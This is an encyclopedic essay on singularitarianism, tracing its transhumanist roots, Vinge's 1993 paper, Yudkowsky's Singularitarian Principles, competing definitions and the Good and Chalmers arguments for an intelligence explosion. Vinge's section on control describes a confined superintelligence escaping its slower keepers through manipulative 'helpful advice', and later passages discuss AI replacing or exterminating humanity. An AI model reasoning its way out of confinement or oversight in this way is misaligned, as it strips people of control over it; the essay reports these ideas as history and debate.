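# Singularitarianism: the transhumanist movement for safe superintelligence and the hope of outliving the body

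## Transhumanism, the singularity and the terms used

Singularitarianism is a strand of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Singularitarians believe that technology can produce a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. They think its arrival could be the best or the worst event in history, and that people should act now to make it go well. Many also hope their minds will outlast their bodies, either inside a computer or in close union with artificial intelligence (AI).

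Singularitarianism grew out of organised transhumanism, which began in the United States in the late 1980s, and the idea of a technological singularity, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made famous in 1993. A person can hold one without the other, and some prominent transhumanists of the 1990s doubted that a singularity was coming.

### Transhumanism and the extropians

The British biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the idea that humanity could transcend itself while remaining human, but he did not turn it into a philosophical position. The present movement began with the philosopher Max More and Tom W. Bell, who launched *Extropy*, a magazine subtitled "Vaccine for Future Shock", in 1988. In 1990 More published the essay that gave transhumanism its current meaning. By his definition, transhumanists seek to continue and accelerate the evolution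 of intelligent life beyond its present human form, through science and technology and guided by "life-promoting principles and values". He repeats this definition in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), edited by More and Vita-More. In the plainer version in the movement's own FAQ, transhumanists want widely available technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities.

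Max More explains the name by dividing it in two ways. "Trans-humanism" refers to the movement's roots in the Enlightenment belief in reason, science and progress that people must bring about themselves. "Transhuman-ism" marks the break with ordinary humanists, who rely on education and culture to improve people. Transhumanists would change human nature itself, because they see it as one point on an evolutionary path and think people have no special reason to be loyal to it. Someone who went far enough along that path would be "posthuman", free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, though More expects posthumans to have problems of their own.

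Extropianism, which was libertarian and optimistic, was the first fully developed version of transhumanist philosophy. Bell coined the word "extropy" as a metaphor, not as a technical opposite of entropy. More's *The Extropian Principles* (1998) defines it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. An extropian is anyone who seeks to increase it. The 1998 edition lists seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. More offered them as a framework open to revision and did not require extropians to believe in any particular technology.

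More softened the politics of his principles between editions. In 1995 one of them was "spontaneous order", which he identified with the free market, and he described society as evolving away from democracy, among other things, and towards a system of power shared among autonomous agents. By 1998 he had replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" and disclaimed attachment to any particular economic structure, though he still opposed coercion and central control by experts. Many transhumanists of the period, perhaps most, shared his broadly libertarian outlook, but liberal democrats became just as prominent during the following decade.

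These people wanted longer lives with no fixed upper limit, and More thought it absurd to accept "natural" limits to the human lifespan meekly. Besides research on ageing, his 1995 text mentions biostasis, the preservation of a body until medicine can repair it, as an interim measure against death, and "uploading", the migration of a personality out of its biological body, as a long-term possibility. They also wanted greater intelligence, through means ranging from meditation and training in critical thinking to drugs, computer networks and the integration of brains with computers. And they wanted the freedom to change their bodies, which More calls "morphological freedom". Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher long active in the movement, argues in More and Vita-More's anthology that this freedom is a negative right, meaning that others may not stop a person from modifying his or her own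 body but are not obliged to help.

This programme does not depend on a singularity, and its principle of practical optimism is even slightly at odds with one. Max More contrasted practical optimism with passive faith, meaning confidence that some external force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", will solve our problems. People could easily place the same faith in a benevolent superintelligence.

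### Vinge's warning

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. Stanislaw Ulam used the word in a historical sense in a 1958 tribute to his fellow mathematician John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design better machines, which then design even better ones.

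Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, brought these ideas together in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a March 1993 symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, because without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody could properly absorb.

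He named four routes by which such a mind might come about:

- Computers may "wake up" and become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

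Every route except the biological one depends largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement over the preceding decades. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Past hardware trends were a thin basis for a date, as he knew, because estimates of the brain's computing power varied enormously in the early 1990s. Some researchers thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, which would leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever wake up. He also expected the software to need many false starts.

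The route through interfaces already contains the idea of merging with machines. Vinge called it "Intelligence Amplification" and thought it was very likely easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He believed it had begun unnoticed. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and that direct links between brain and computer would take this further. He had hoped this approach would also be safer, since people would take part in the change instead of watching it, but he ended up unconvinced. He worried that amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite". He also thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder, because humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly.

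Much of the essay concerns control, about which Vinge was pessimistic. He saw no prospect of a ban, because advances in automation bring such economic and military advantage that a country which forbids them only lets someone else get there first. He also doubted that a superintelligence could be kept locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to give them that led to escape. He expected rules built into the machine's mind to fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He considered human extinction possible and thought there might be worse outcomes, in which minds of roughly human ability survived only as components of greater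 minds.

The prisoner in the house only thinks fast, and Vinge called that kind of mind "weakly" superhuman. He reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different quality. He suspected that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would still not reach any human insight, and he believed that most speculation about superintelligence had overlooked the difference between speed and quality.

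Vinge held that people cannot prevent the singularity, but that they are the ones who start it. Small things set off even the largest avalanche, so he thought people had some freedom to choose the initial conditions, although it may not be clear which nudge is right. Singularitarians later built on this idea. In a later annotation, which More and Vita-More print with the essay, he wrote that the value of foresight depends on how fast the change happens. A "hard takeoff", in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, would be very hard to plan for, while a "soft takeoff" over decades or more would leave time for thought and experiment.

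### Three senses of "singularity"

By the 2000s people were using the word "singularity" for several things. In a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI, its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the usages into three schools.

For the school of Good and Yudkowsky, the singularity is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process grows like a nuclear chain reaction until it reaches physical limits.

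In the sense associated with Vinge, the singularity is a horizon of prediction. This view holds that a world with minds greater than ours will differ in kind from anything we know. The strong version adds that nobody can foresee that world at all, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with chess. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have to play at its level.

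The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of a third meaning of "singularity", a period of very fast technical change. Technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, although people expect the future to bring only as much change as their own past did. According to the summary on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, adherents point out that the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 years before them. In the strong version, technological progress follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to date future inventions with fair precision.

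Yudkowsky observed that the modest forms of these claims support one another, but the strong forms contradict one another. For example, someone might try to describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast assumes that the period after superintelligence can be predicted, which is incompatible with the strong horizon thesis. It also assumes that progress keeps its old pace once the researchers are machines, which believers in an intelligence explosion deny.

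The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted one sense of "singularity" and rejected another. In a debate on Vinge's idea, included in More and Vita-More's anthology, he called the singularity one of the more likely scenarios and thought a superintelligence might follow within a few years of adequate hardware. But he doubted that the singularity would be unpredictable. The superintelligence's makers would presumably choose its values, and unless they made a serious mistake, those values would shape the world that followed. Anyone who could work out the makers' likely values could therefore say something about the result. He was also fairly confident that such a mind would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

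That last forecast is bold, and Bostrom conceded that we might be unable to imagine what life in such a future would feel like. He also argued, more convincingly, that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to bring it about in a good way, because no present action would have foreseeable effects on it. Anyone who wants to guide the singularity must therefore reject the strong horizon thesis. Vinge's remark about initial conditions implies the same.

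In the same debate, the economist Robin Hanson made a different argument against the horizon. Vinge had compared our grasp of posthuman minds to a goldfish's grasp of ours. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can reason in general terms about minds quite unlike their own. He thought the future becomes gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point past which we can foresee nothing. Max More agreed that technical change would accelerate but doubted the sudden leap. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and institutions.

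Singularitarians usually use "the singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change they expect to follow. This definition does not specify how abrupt the change would be or how much of it anyone can foresee.

### Uploading, merging and cognitive immortality

Uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The idea rests on functionalism, a theory of mind that most transhumanists accept. Functionalism defines a belief or a desire by its causal role, so a mind needs some physical medium, but that medium does not have to be neurons.

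Merging means joining a living brain to AI so closely that the two think as one system. It would require a brain–computer interface (a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer) with far more capacity than medical patients need. In 1998, More expected something similar, writing that people would finally integrate intelligent technology into themselves in "a posthuman synthesis".

Cognitive immortality is the indefinite continuation of a person's mind by technical means, whatever happens to the body. The older transhumanist aim of stopping ageing would instead preserve the mind by keeping the body alive. "Immortality" is a loose word here because it may not mean living forever. Vinge thought it achievable in the best of futures, but added that it might only mean a life as long as the universe can be made to last.

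He also doubted that immortality would satisfy the wish behind it. He argued that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. To go on living, it would have to grow, and once it had grown great enough and looked back, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" If minds could copy pieces of themselves and join them to others, he was not sure that the self would keep its old boundaries.

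## What makes someone a singularitarian

Writers who have called themselves singularitarians disagree about what the name requires. Some say a singularitarian doesn't have to take any action, and others don't require hope. In the movement's founding text, Eliezer Yudkowsky even allowed for a singularity that no human survives.

### From believer to activist

The usual account credits the word to Mark Plus, an extropian also known as Mark Potts, who in 1991 defined a singularitarian as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". The evidence for the date is thin. The usual source is Jonathon Keats's *Virtual Words*, a 2010 book on the language of technology. The extropians had a lexicon of their own coinages, which first appeared in the early 1990s and had its last real update in 1994. When More (2001) circulated a new version on 23 December 2001, he remarked that he had not yet tried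 to add "the obvious ones", such as "singularitarian". Yet the lexicon does credit Plus with "evoluture", a half-serious word from June 1991 for an organism that evolved and had no creator. So the extropians were recording Plus's coinages from that year, and either they missed "singularitarian" or it had not caught on.

The gap does not refute the 1991 date. The extropians already had the noun, since More's lexicon takes "singularity" from Vinge and dates it to 1986, seven years before Vinge's NASA paper. The evidence that Plus coined the term is stronger than the evidence for the date. Yudkowsky later wrote, in a passage quoted by editors of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that Plus coined the term "but didn't do much with it". When Yudkowsky decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for "ownership of the word", and Plus agreed. In 2007 Nick Tarleton, who counted himself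 a singularitarian, commented on a critic's blog post, Dale's *Still More on Superlativity*, that as far as he recalled the word had begun as an insult. Two other commenters told him he was wrong.

Plus's exact wording is also uncertain. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) quotes an earlier definition, which Yudkowsky says was not his, of a singularitarian as someone who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". If this was Plus's wording, his singularitarian was already an advocate, but only of an idea. Yudkowsky took "-arian" to mean an active advocate rather than a believer, and "Singularity" to mean the event itself rather than the idea of it. He redefined a singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity".

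Yudkowsky was also trying to organise singularitarians at the time. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) listed the technologies and resources he thought were needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to do the work. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000. By then the movement had a mailing list but was still arguing about its name, and John Smart asked for a formal vote between "Singularitarians" and "Singularians". When someone else suggested "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap and denied having authority over any other singularitarian.

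### The Singularitarian Principles

The *Principles* are dated 1 January 2000, but the surviving text is a revision of 19 April 2001 that mixes older and newer passages. In one place Yudkowsky hopes that things will pick up "shortly, with the creation of the Singularity Institute", which was nine months old by the time of the revision. In another he recalls having been sure that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, and adds that matters have become more complicated "with the invention of Friendly AI", his name for a superintelligence designed to be reliably benevolent. He had noticed in October 2000 that the document needed revising, and he eventually declared everything he had dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". The *Principles* are therefore good evidence of what the founder thought when the movement began, but not of what he or anyone else has thought since.

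In an early draft he tried to make every principle an absolute test that would apply even to an AI. This forced him to hedge the principles so heavily that most of them were no longer interesting. In the final version, four principles define a singularitarian and five describe what singularitarians tend to be like. A person can reject most of the nine and still be a singularitarian, but someone who fits none of them is "almost certainly not a Singularitarian". The core definition is someone who believes it is desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and who works to that end.

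The first defining principle, Singularity, allows very different expectations of the future. One singularitarian may expect only enormous economic growth that ends poverty and hunger, while another expects nanocomputers to replace the mass of the planet and every human to live as an upload in a private paradise. Yudkowsky thought that both should divide their efforts in about the same way. But he thought that imagining a far greater mind changes people, because those who try to picture a perfectly rational being start to notice which of their own habits of thought are merely human, and may try to correct them.

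Yudkowsky treated activism as a matter of degree and rated it in percentages. He put helping when a chance arises at 25 per cent, looking for chances at 50 per cent, and planning on a large scale and creating opportunities at 80 per cent. He meant these figures to measure a person's will to act more than their achievements. Many singularitarians had nothing to do at the time except wait, but he still counted them if they had that will.

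The ultratechnology rule requires the singularity to be a natural event that people bring about through technology. Yudkowsky's test is whether you do it by pressing a button or by chanting a spell. The rule also excludes greater intelligence that comes from a new personal philosophy, because the hardware, which for him includes the brain, has to improve. Religious believers may join if they keep religious terms separate from the singularity, for example by calling it a natural event that will trigger Armageddon. Their faith may motivate them but must not affect the engineering.

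Globalism concerns who gets to take part. A woman might want to be the first person to upload because she thinks that person will "win all the marbles." She would be working for an event that qualifies as the singularity, but Yudkowsky calls her a posthumanist, not a singularitarian. He compares her to a man who wants liberty only for himself. That man is not a libertarian, because he could be just as happy with a dictatorship if he were the dictator. Someone who wants liberty for everyone is a libertarian, even if their reasons are entirely selfish.

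Globalism requires singularitarians to be willing to share whatever fate they expect for most of humanity, but it does not require them to be altruistic. They may be "in it for the godhood", as long as they believe that godhood is available to everybody else. They may expect the first group with advanced AI to control the universe, as long as they would let a fellow singularitarian get there first.

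Yudkowsky added Ultratechnology and Globalism to the definition to protect the movement from people whom the core definition would have let in. He expected publicity to attract "a lot of loonies" who would distort the idea, and he worried that without Globalism people would call singularitarians Nazis and be right. Neither rule follows from the core definition, since the woman who wants to be the only upload still thinks greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works for it.

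The hope of outliving the body appears only among the descriptive principles, under Apotheosis, where Yudkowsky described the prospect of endless growth for every human being and "life without bound, without end". He contrasted this with the 150,000 people who die each day, and said he had taken up the subject to solve all the world's problems, including death. He admitted that Apotheosis might be impossible, because superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of us and might break us up "into spare atoms". He hoped all singularitarians would accept it as a possibility, but it did not have to be their first priority, so by his rules someone who has no wish to live forever can be a singularitarian.

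Solidarity is the belief that humanity must face superintelligence sooner or later and is most likely to survive if it gets there quickly. Nonsuppression forbids singularitarians to stop other people from developing a technology, even one they expect to be disastrous. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, would inevitably lead to a short global war, but he still argued against banning or regulating it. He made an exception for projects that deliberately act against you, and he favoured preventing the spread of dangerous technologies that already exist.

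The principle called Intelligence is an argument for humility. A Neanderthal could not have followed our debates about morality, and Yudkowsky thought he would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He concluded that there must be equally important arguments that nobody had found yet, and that a greater mind would find them. He allowed that he might be a fanatic but promised not to be "a stupid fanatic", and the same respect for intelligence was supposed to protect the movement from fanaticism.

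Under the principle of independence, a singularitarian treats the singularity as a personal goal and would carry on even if every other singularitarian died in "a tragic trucking accident". In Yudkowsky's example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan, and Bob uses the money to hire Carol. None of them owes the others gratitude or obedience, because each is using the others to reach a personal goal. Yudkowsky called this principle controversial and warned that it might reflect his personal philosophy more than the other principles did.

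### Other definitions

In *Singularitarian FAQ*, a guide from the movement's early years, Gordon Worley defines a singularitarian as someone who "advocates and works to produce the Singularity", so merely expecting it is not enough. He says singularitarians work only on technologies that lead to the singularity and leave other work until afterwards, when progress will be easier or the problem will have disappeared. They want collaborators who can help write an AI, and they have little interest in winning over the general public.

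Worley and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the singularity is inevitable. Worley reports that singularitarians think it is and therefore concentrate on making it safe, although he also believes that if it has not come by 2030, some disaster has probably prevented it. Yudkowsky described it as a possible outcome with ordinary causes, and thought people had to work for it for that reason. Yudkowsky's position is more consistent for an activist, because work cannot make an inevitable singularity more likely and can only affect when it comes and how well it goes.

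Michael Anissimov, another writer from the movement, wants to reserve the word "singularitarian" for people who advocate developing superintelligence. His definition is narrower than Yudkowsky's because it excludes people who use "singularity" to mean only fast economic progress, but it is also wider because it doesn't require that everyone share the result.

Ray Kurzweil changed the meaning much more in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defines a singularitarian as someone who "understands the Singularity" and has thought about what it implies "for his or her own life". A person doesn't have to act on the Singularity or want it to meet this definition. The definition also depends on his own sense of "singularity", a period of very fast change that he calls neither utopian nor dystopian. Kurzweil called himself a singularitarian in a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian".

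The two camps worked together for some years. Yudkowsky's institute and Kurzweil launched the annual Singularity Summit in 2006, and a separate Singularity University opened in 2009 to teach future leaders about accelerating change. According to the essay *The Singularity Wars* (2013), the university and the institute had almost nothing in common except the word "Singularity". Meanwhile, people began to use "singularitarian" more loosely. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* says that some apply it to anyone who predicts a singularity. It adds that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

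The British futurist David Wood, who has "singularitarian" on his business card, requires a set of beliefs. He sets them out in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, and they concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for Wood means AI with at least as much common sense and general knowledge as any human. His recap has seven points:

- Nothing magical or metaphysical prevents AI from matching and surpassing human general intelligence.
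- Nothing of that kind makes an AGI care about human flourishing either.
- A system much more intelligent than we are may depart from its programming, as humans depart from the instincts evolution gave them.
- Even if an ideal AGI would support human flourishing, the one people actually build may fall short of the ideal.
- The danger comes from mistakes and from goals that differ from ours, and does not require malice.
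- Nobody can confidently set an earliest or a latest date for AGI.
- The result could be catastrophic or wonderful.

This list gives no advice. Wood puts his advice, on subjects such as responsible development and enforcement, in a separate set of recommendations, which Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* introduces. He also sets a lower threshold for the singularity than Yudkowsky and Vinge, who both require a mind greater than ours. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, he defines it as the emergence of AGI and the transformation of the human condition that goes with it, so a machine of human ability would be enough to start it.

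Yudkowsky, who founded the movement, might not have qualified as a singularitarian in 2001 by Wood's criteria. These include the belief that intelligence by itself does not imply ethics, which Wood supports by pointing to clever but unethical people in politics, crime and business. In the revised *Principles*, Yudkowsky still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, though he no longer knew whether such ethics would look to us like kindness.

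### Hard cases

Whether someone at the edge of the movement counts as a singularitarian depends on the definition. Everyone in the table is assumed to be actively working for the singularity, except the idle forecaster and the supporter of a ban.

| Person | Yudkowsky | Worley | Anissimov | Kurzweil | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the singularity and does nothing | No | No | No | Yes, after some reflection | Yes |
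| Wants to be the only upload | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies it with the Apocalypse | Yes, on conditions | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Wants superintelligence banned for decades | Arguable | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Is content for machines to replace humanity | Yes, on conditions | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions differ on whether to include a forecaster who does nothing about the singularity. Yudkowsky would exclude her because she does not want to help, although he counted people who were waiting for something useful to do. Under Kurzweil's definition, she counts only once she asks what her forecasts mean for her own life, even if she then changes nothing. Wood would include her if she held his seven beliefs. Depending on the definition used, a count of the world's singularitarians could come out at a few hundred or many thousands.

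Only Yudkowsky's definition clearly excludes someone who wants to be the sole upload. Worley expected that everyone would be able to live forever if they liked, but he did not include this in his definition. Whether Anissimov's definition excludes such a person depends on whether wanting superintelligence for oneself amounts to advocating it. Kurzweil and Wood define a singularitarian by what the person has understood or believes, so someone with a selfish plan can qualify. This is a weakness in their definitions if the word is supposed to name a movement, because other singularitarians could hardly cooperate with someone who would consider it a failure if they succeeded.

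For Yudkowsky, whether a believer in the Apocalypse can be a singularitarian depends on what the belief leads him to do. Yudkowsky accepts someone who works on AI because he thinks it will fulfil a prophecy, but would prefer him to mention the prophecy once at most. Someone who wants Armageddon for its own sake should, he says, call himself "an Armageddonist". Worley defines the singularity as technological and does not ask about anyone's religion. Wood's list is harder to combine with prophecy, because a believer who thinks he knows the date or the outcome in advance has to reject the last two points. Kurzweil's definition raises a similar doubt. He thinks the singularity is neither utopian nor dystopian, and might say that a person who takes it for the end of the world has not understood it.

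The most important case for the movement's later history is someone who supports a ban, because Yudkowsky eventually stopped wanting the singularity to come quickly. Suppose she wants superintelligence eventually but thinks nobody can build it safely for several decades. Worley excludes her, because he wants the singularity as soon as it can safely happen and asks frightened readers to help make the technology safe rather than block the work. Yudkowsky's text supports either answer. A ban breaks Nonsuppression and goes against Solidarity, but those principles only describe singularitarians, and someone can break them and still be one. The definition itself allows a singularitarian to favour "only a particular kind of Singularity". If a delay makes a good singularity more likely, she can say she is working towards it.

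She has no such defence if she wants the ban to be permanent. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an open letter from October 2026 in which the essayist Scott Alexander drew this distinction to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Alexander wanted scientists to have the time and resources to make superintelligence safe, but he rejected a permanent ban because it would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". His position keeps the singularitarian goal and accepts a delay in reaching it. Torres, a critic of the movement, regards it as a commitment to replacing humanity in the long run. A supporter of a permanent ban could still hold all seven of Wood's beliefs, and would then count as a singularitarian despite not wanting a singularity. This suggests that Wood has defined a view of AI risk more than membership of a movement.

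The last case became topical when Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, wrote about humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then hands over control. In August 2014, in a tweet quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk had written "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. But on 5 October 2026 he described that role as a way for humanity to succeed, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

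Many readers took the post as a wish to see humanity replaced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying, and Dean Ball of OpenAI understood Musk to mean that we are building a successor species. In *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026), Mother Jones connected the post with "AI successionism", the belief that humans are a stepping-stone to a worthier successor. It asked xAI whether this was company policy, but xAI did not immediately reply. In February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already concluded from a long interview, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that Musk was not very concerned about whether humans survive, provided the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

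That is a critic's summary, and the post itself does not mention human extinction. A superintelligence could spread to the stars while people go on living on Earth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post as a new version of Musk's old warning and reported that he still has concerns about AI safety. The post shows that he can now imagine counting such a future as a success, but not that he would accept human extinction to achieve it.

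Under the *Principles*, someone who would accept human extinction can still be a singularitarian. Under Globalism, Yudkowsky wrote that a member may expect the singularity to exterminate humanity "and go on to better things", but must then expect to die too. Under Solidarity, he imagined a "Shiva-Singularity", in which everyone knows for certain that any superintelligence will kill us all. He thought humanity might still share this as a goal, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age, though he found it much less attractive than Apotheosis.

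This is hard to reconcile with later descriptions of the movement. LessWrong's entry says that early singularitarians wanted a singularity "for the benefit of humanity as a whole". Most of them did hope for that, but the founding definition did not require it. Worley comes closer to requiring it, since he lists among the disasters to prevent an "evil AI" that takes all matter for its own use, including matter that other intelligences are using. A successionist might answer that the AI they have in mind would be good, and Worley's short definition gives no way to settle that argument.

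Globalism would be a bigger problem for a successionist who expected to survive humanity's replacement. A rich man who was content for machines to replace humanity while he lived on as an upload would fail the test in the same way as the woman who wanted to be the only one. He would also have to be glad if a rival company built the superintelligence, which would be hard for anyone running a competing company.

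Musk raised another difficulty in January 2026, when he posted that we have already entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity". The source for this is an opinion piece in Fair Observer, and Mowshowitz warns that Musk's timelines mean nothing. The claim is easier to defend if "singularity" means Kurzweil's period of rapid change than if it means the arrival of a mind greater than ours. If it were true, though, several of the definitions would no longer apply, because nobody can "work to produce" an event that has already begun or increase its chances, and believing in it would no longer distinguish singularitarians from other people.

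Yudkowsky began the *Principles* with this problem. He pictured the last few years before the event as "a madhouse", in which everyone who took the singularity seriously would try to do something about it, and he asked who would count as a singularitarian then. His answer, "a friend of the Singularity", does not help much, because its friends might want opposite things by then. They could still try to guide it, but his and Worley's short definitions do not mention guidance.

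## The argument that a singularity is possible

The usual argument for a singularity comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

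Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion is too strong. He gave a reason to think that a machine better than us at design could build a better machine than we could, but he did not show how much better it would be or how long the work would take. If each machine improved on the last by less and less, there would be progress but no explosion.

### Chalmers's three premises

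The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

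- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers's conclusion is more modest than most singularitarian forecasts. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Lacking the ability in the first place does not count, since the argument would then be nearly trivial. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained on the website of the IEET, a think tank close to transhumanism, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, though only by comparison with people and mice.

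Chalmers has two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could behave as we do and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He thinks the most important remaining objection is that some nonphysical process in the brain affects what people do and cannot be emulated. He sees little evidence for such a process but does not consider the question settled.

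The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction, the present method of making human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, because people who get better at it do not have more intelligent children. Whole brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, although emulated researchers on fast hardware might find another way to increase intelligence. Machine learning looks extendible, because its designers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. A critic who rejects this premise has to claim that humans are near a limit, either of intelligence itself or of what people are able to create. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to reach such a limit recently.

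In *Singularity Analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) answered Max More's doubts about a sudden leap from human-level AI to superintelligence. He conceded that humans all have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could mean that every mind gets stuck there. But he replied that the human brain is wired by a simpler process under genetic control, not by human intelligence, so a limit on brains need not apply to a mind that can rewrite its own program. He also thought that an AI with every human ability would already be well past human level. He compared it to the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue built into his mind, able to check a million moves in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky expected AI to stall before reaching human level, until it understood its own architecture, and then to quickly surpass humanity. He called this a guess and repeated that More could be right.

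The third premise is Good's argument, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers uses this halving sequence to show how the thesis could fail, and he calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. He still finds the thesis plausible, because small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. He compares Alan Turing, whose abilities led to the computer, with an average person, whose abilities lead to "nothing of importance".

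The argument doesn't have to assume that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Chalmers replaces intelligence with any ability that lets a system create systems with more of that ability, and suggests programming as a candidate. Other abilities will then grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. He finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. He thinks motives are the most likely obstacle to a singularity, because people, or the machines themselves, may decide not to create anything more intelligent.

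### The doubling calculation

Worley explains the feedback loop in his FAQ with an example about speed. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as the one it runs on, moves to the new processor, and designs the next one in half the time. If the first design takes time T, the whole series takes

T + T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + … = 2T.

If each doubling in speed takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Yudkowsky used this reasoning in 1996 with a first doubling that takes two years, so speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physical laws would stop the process at some point, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits.

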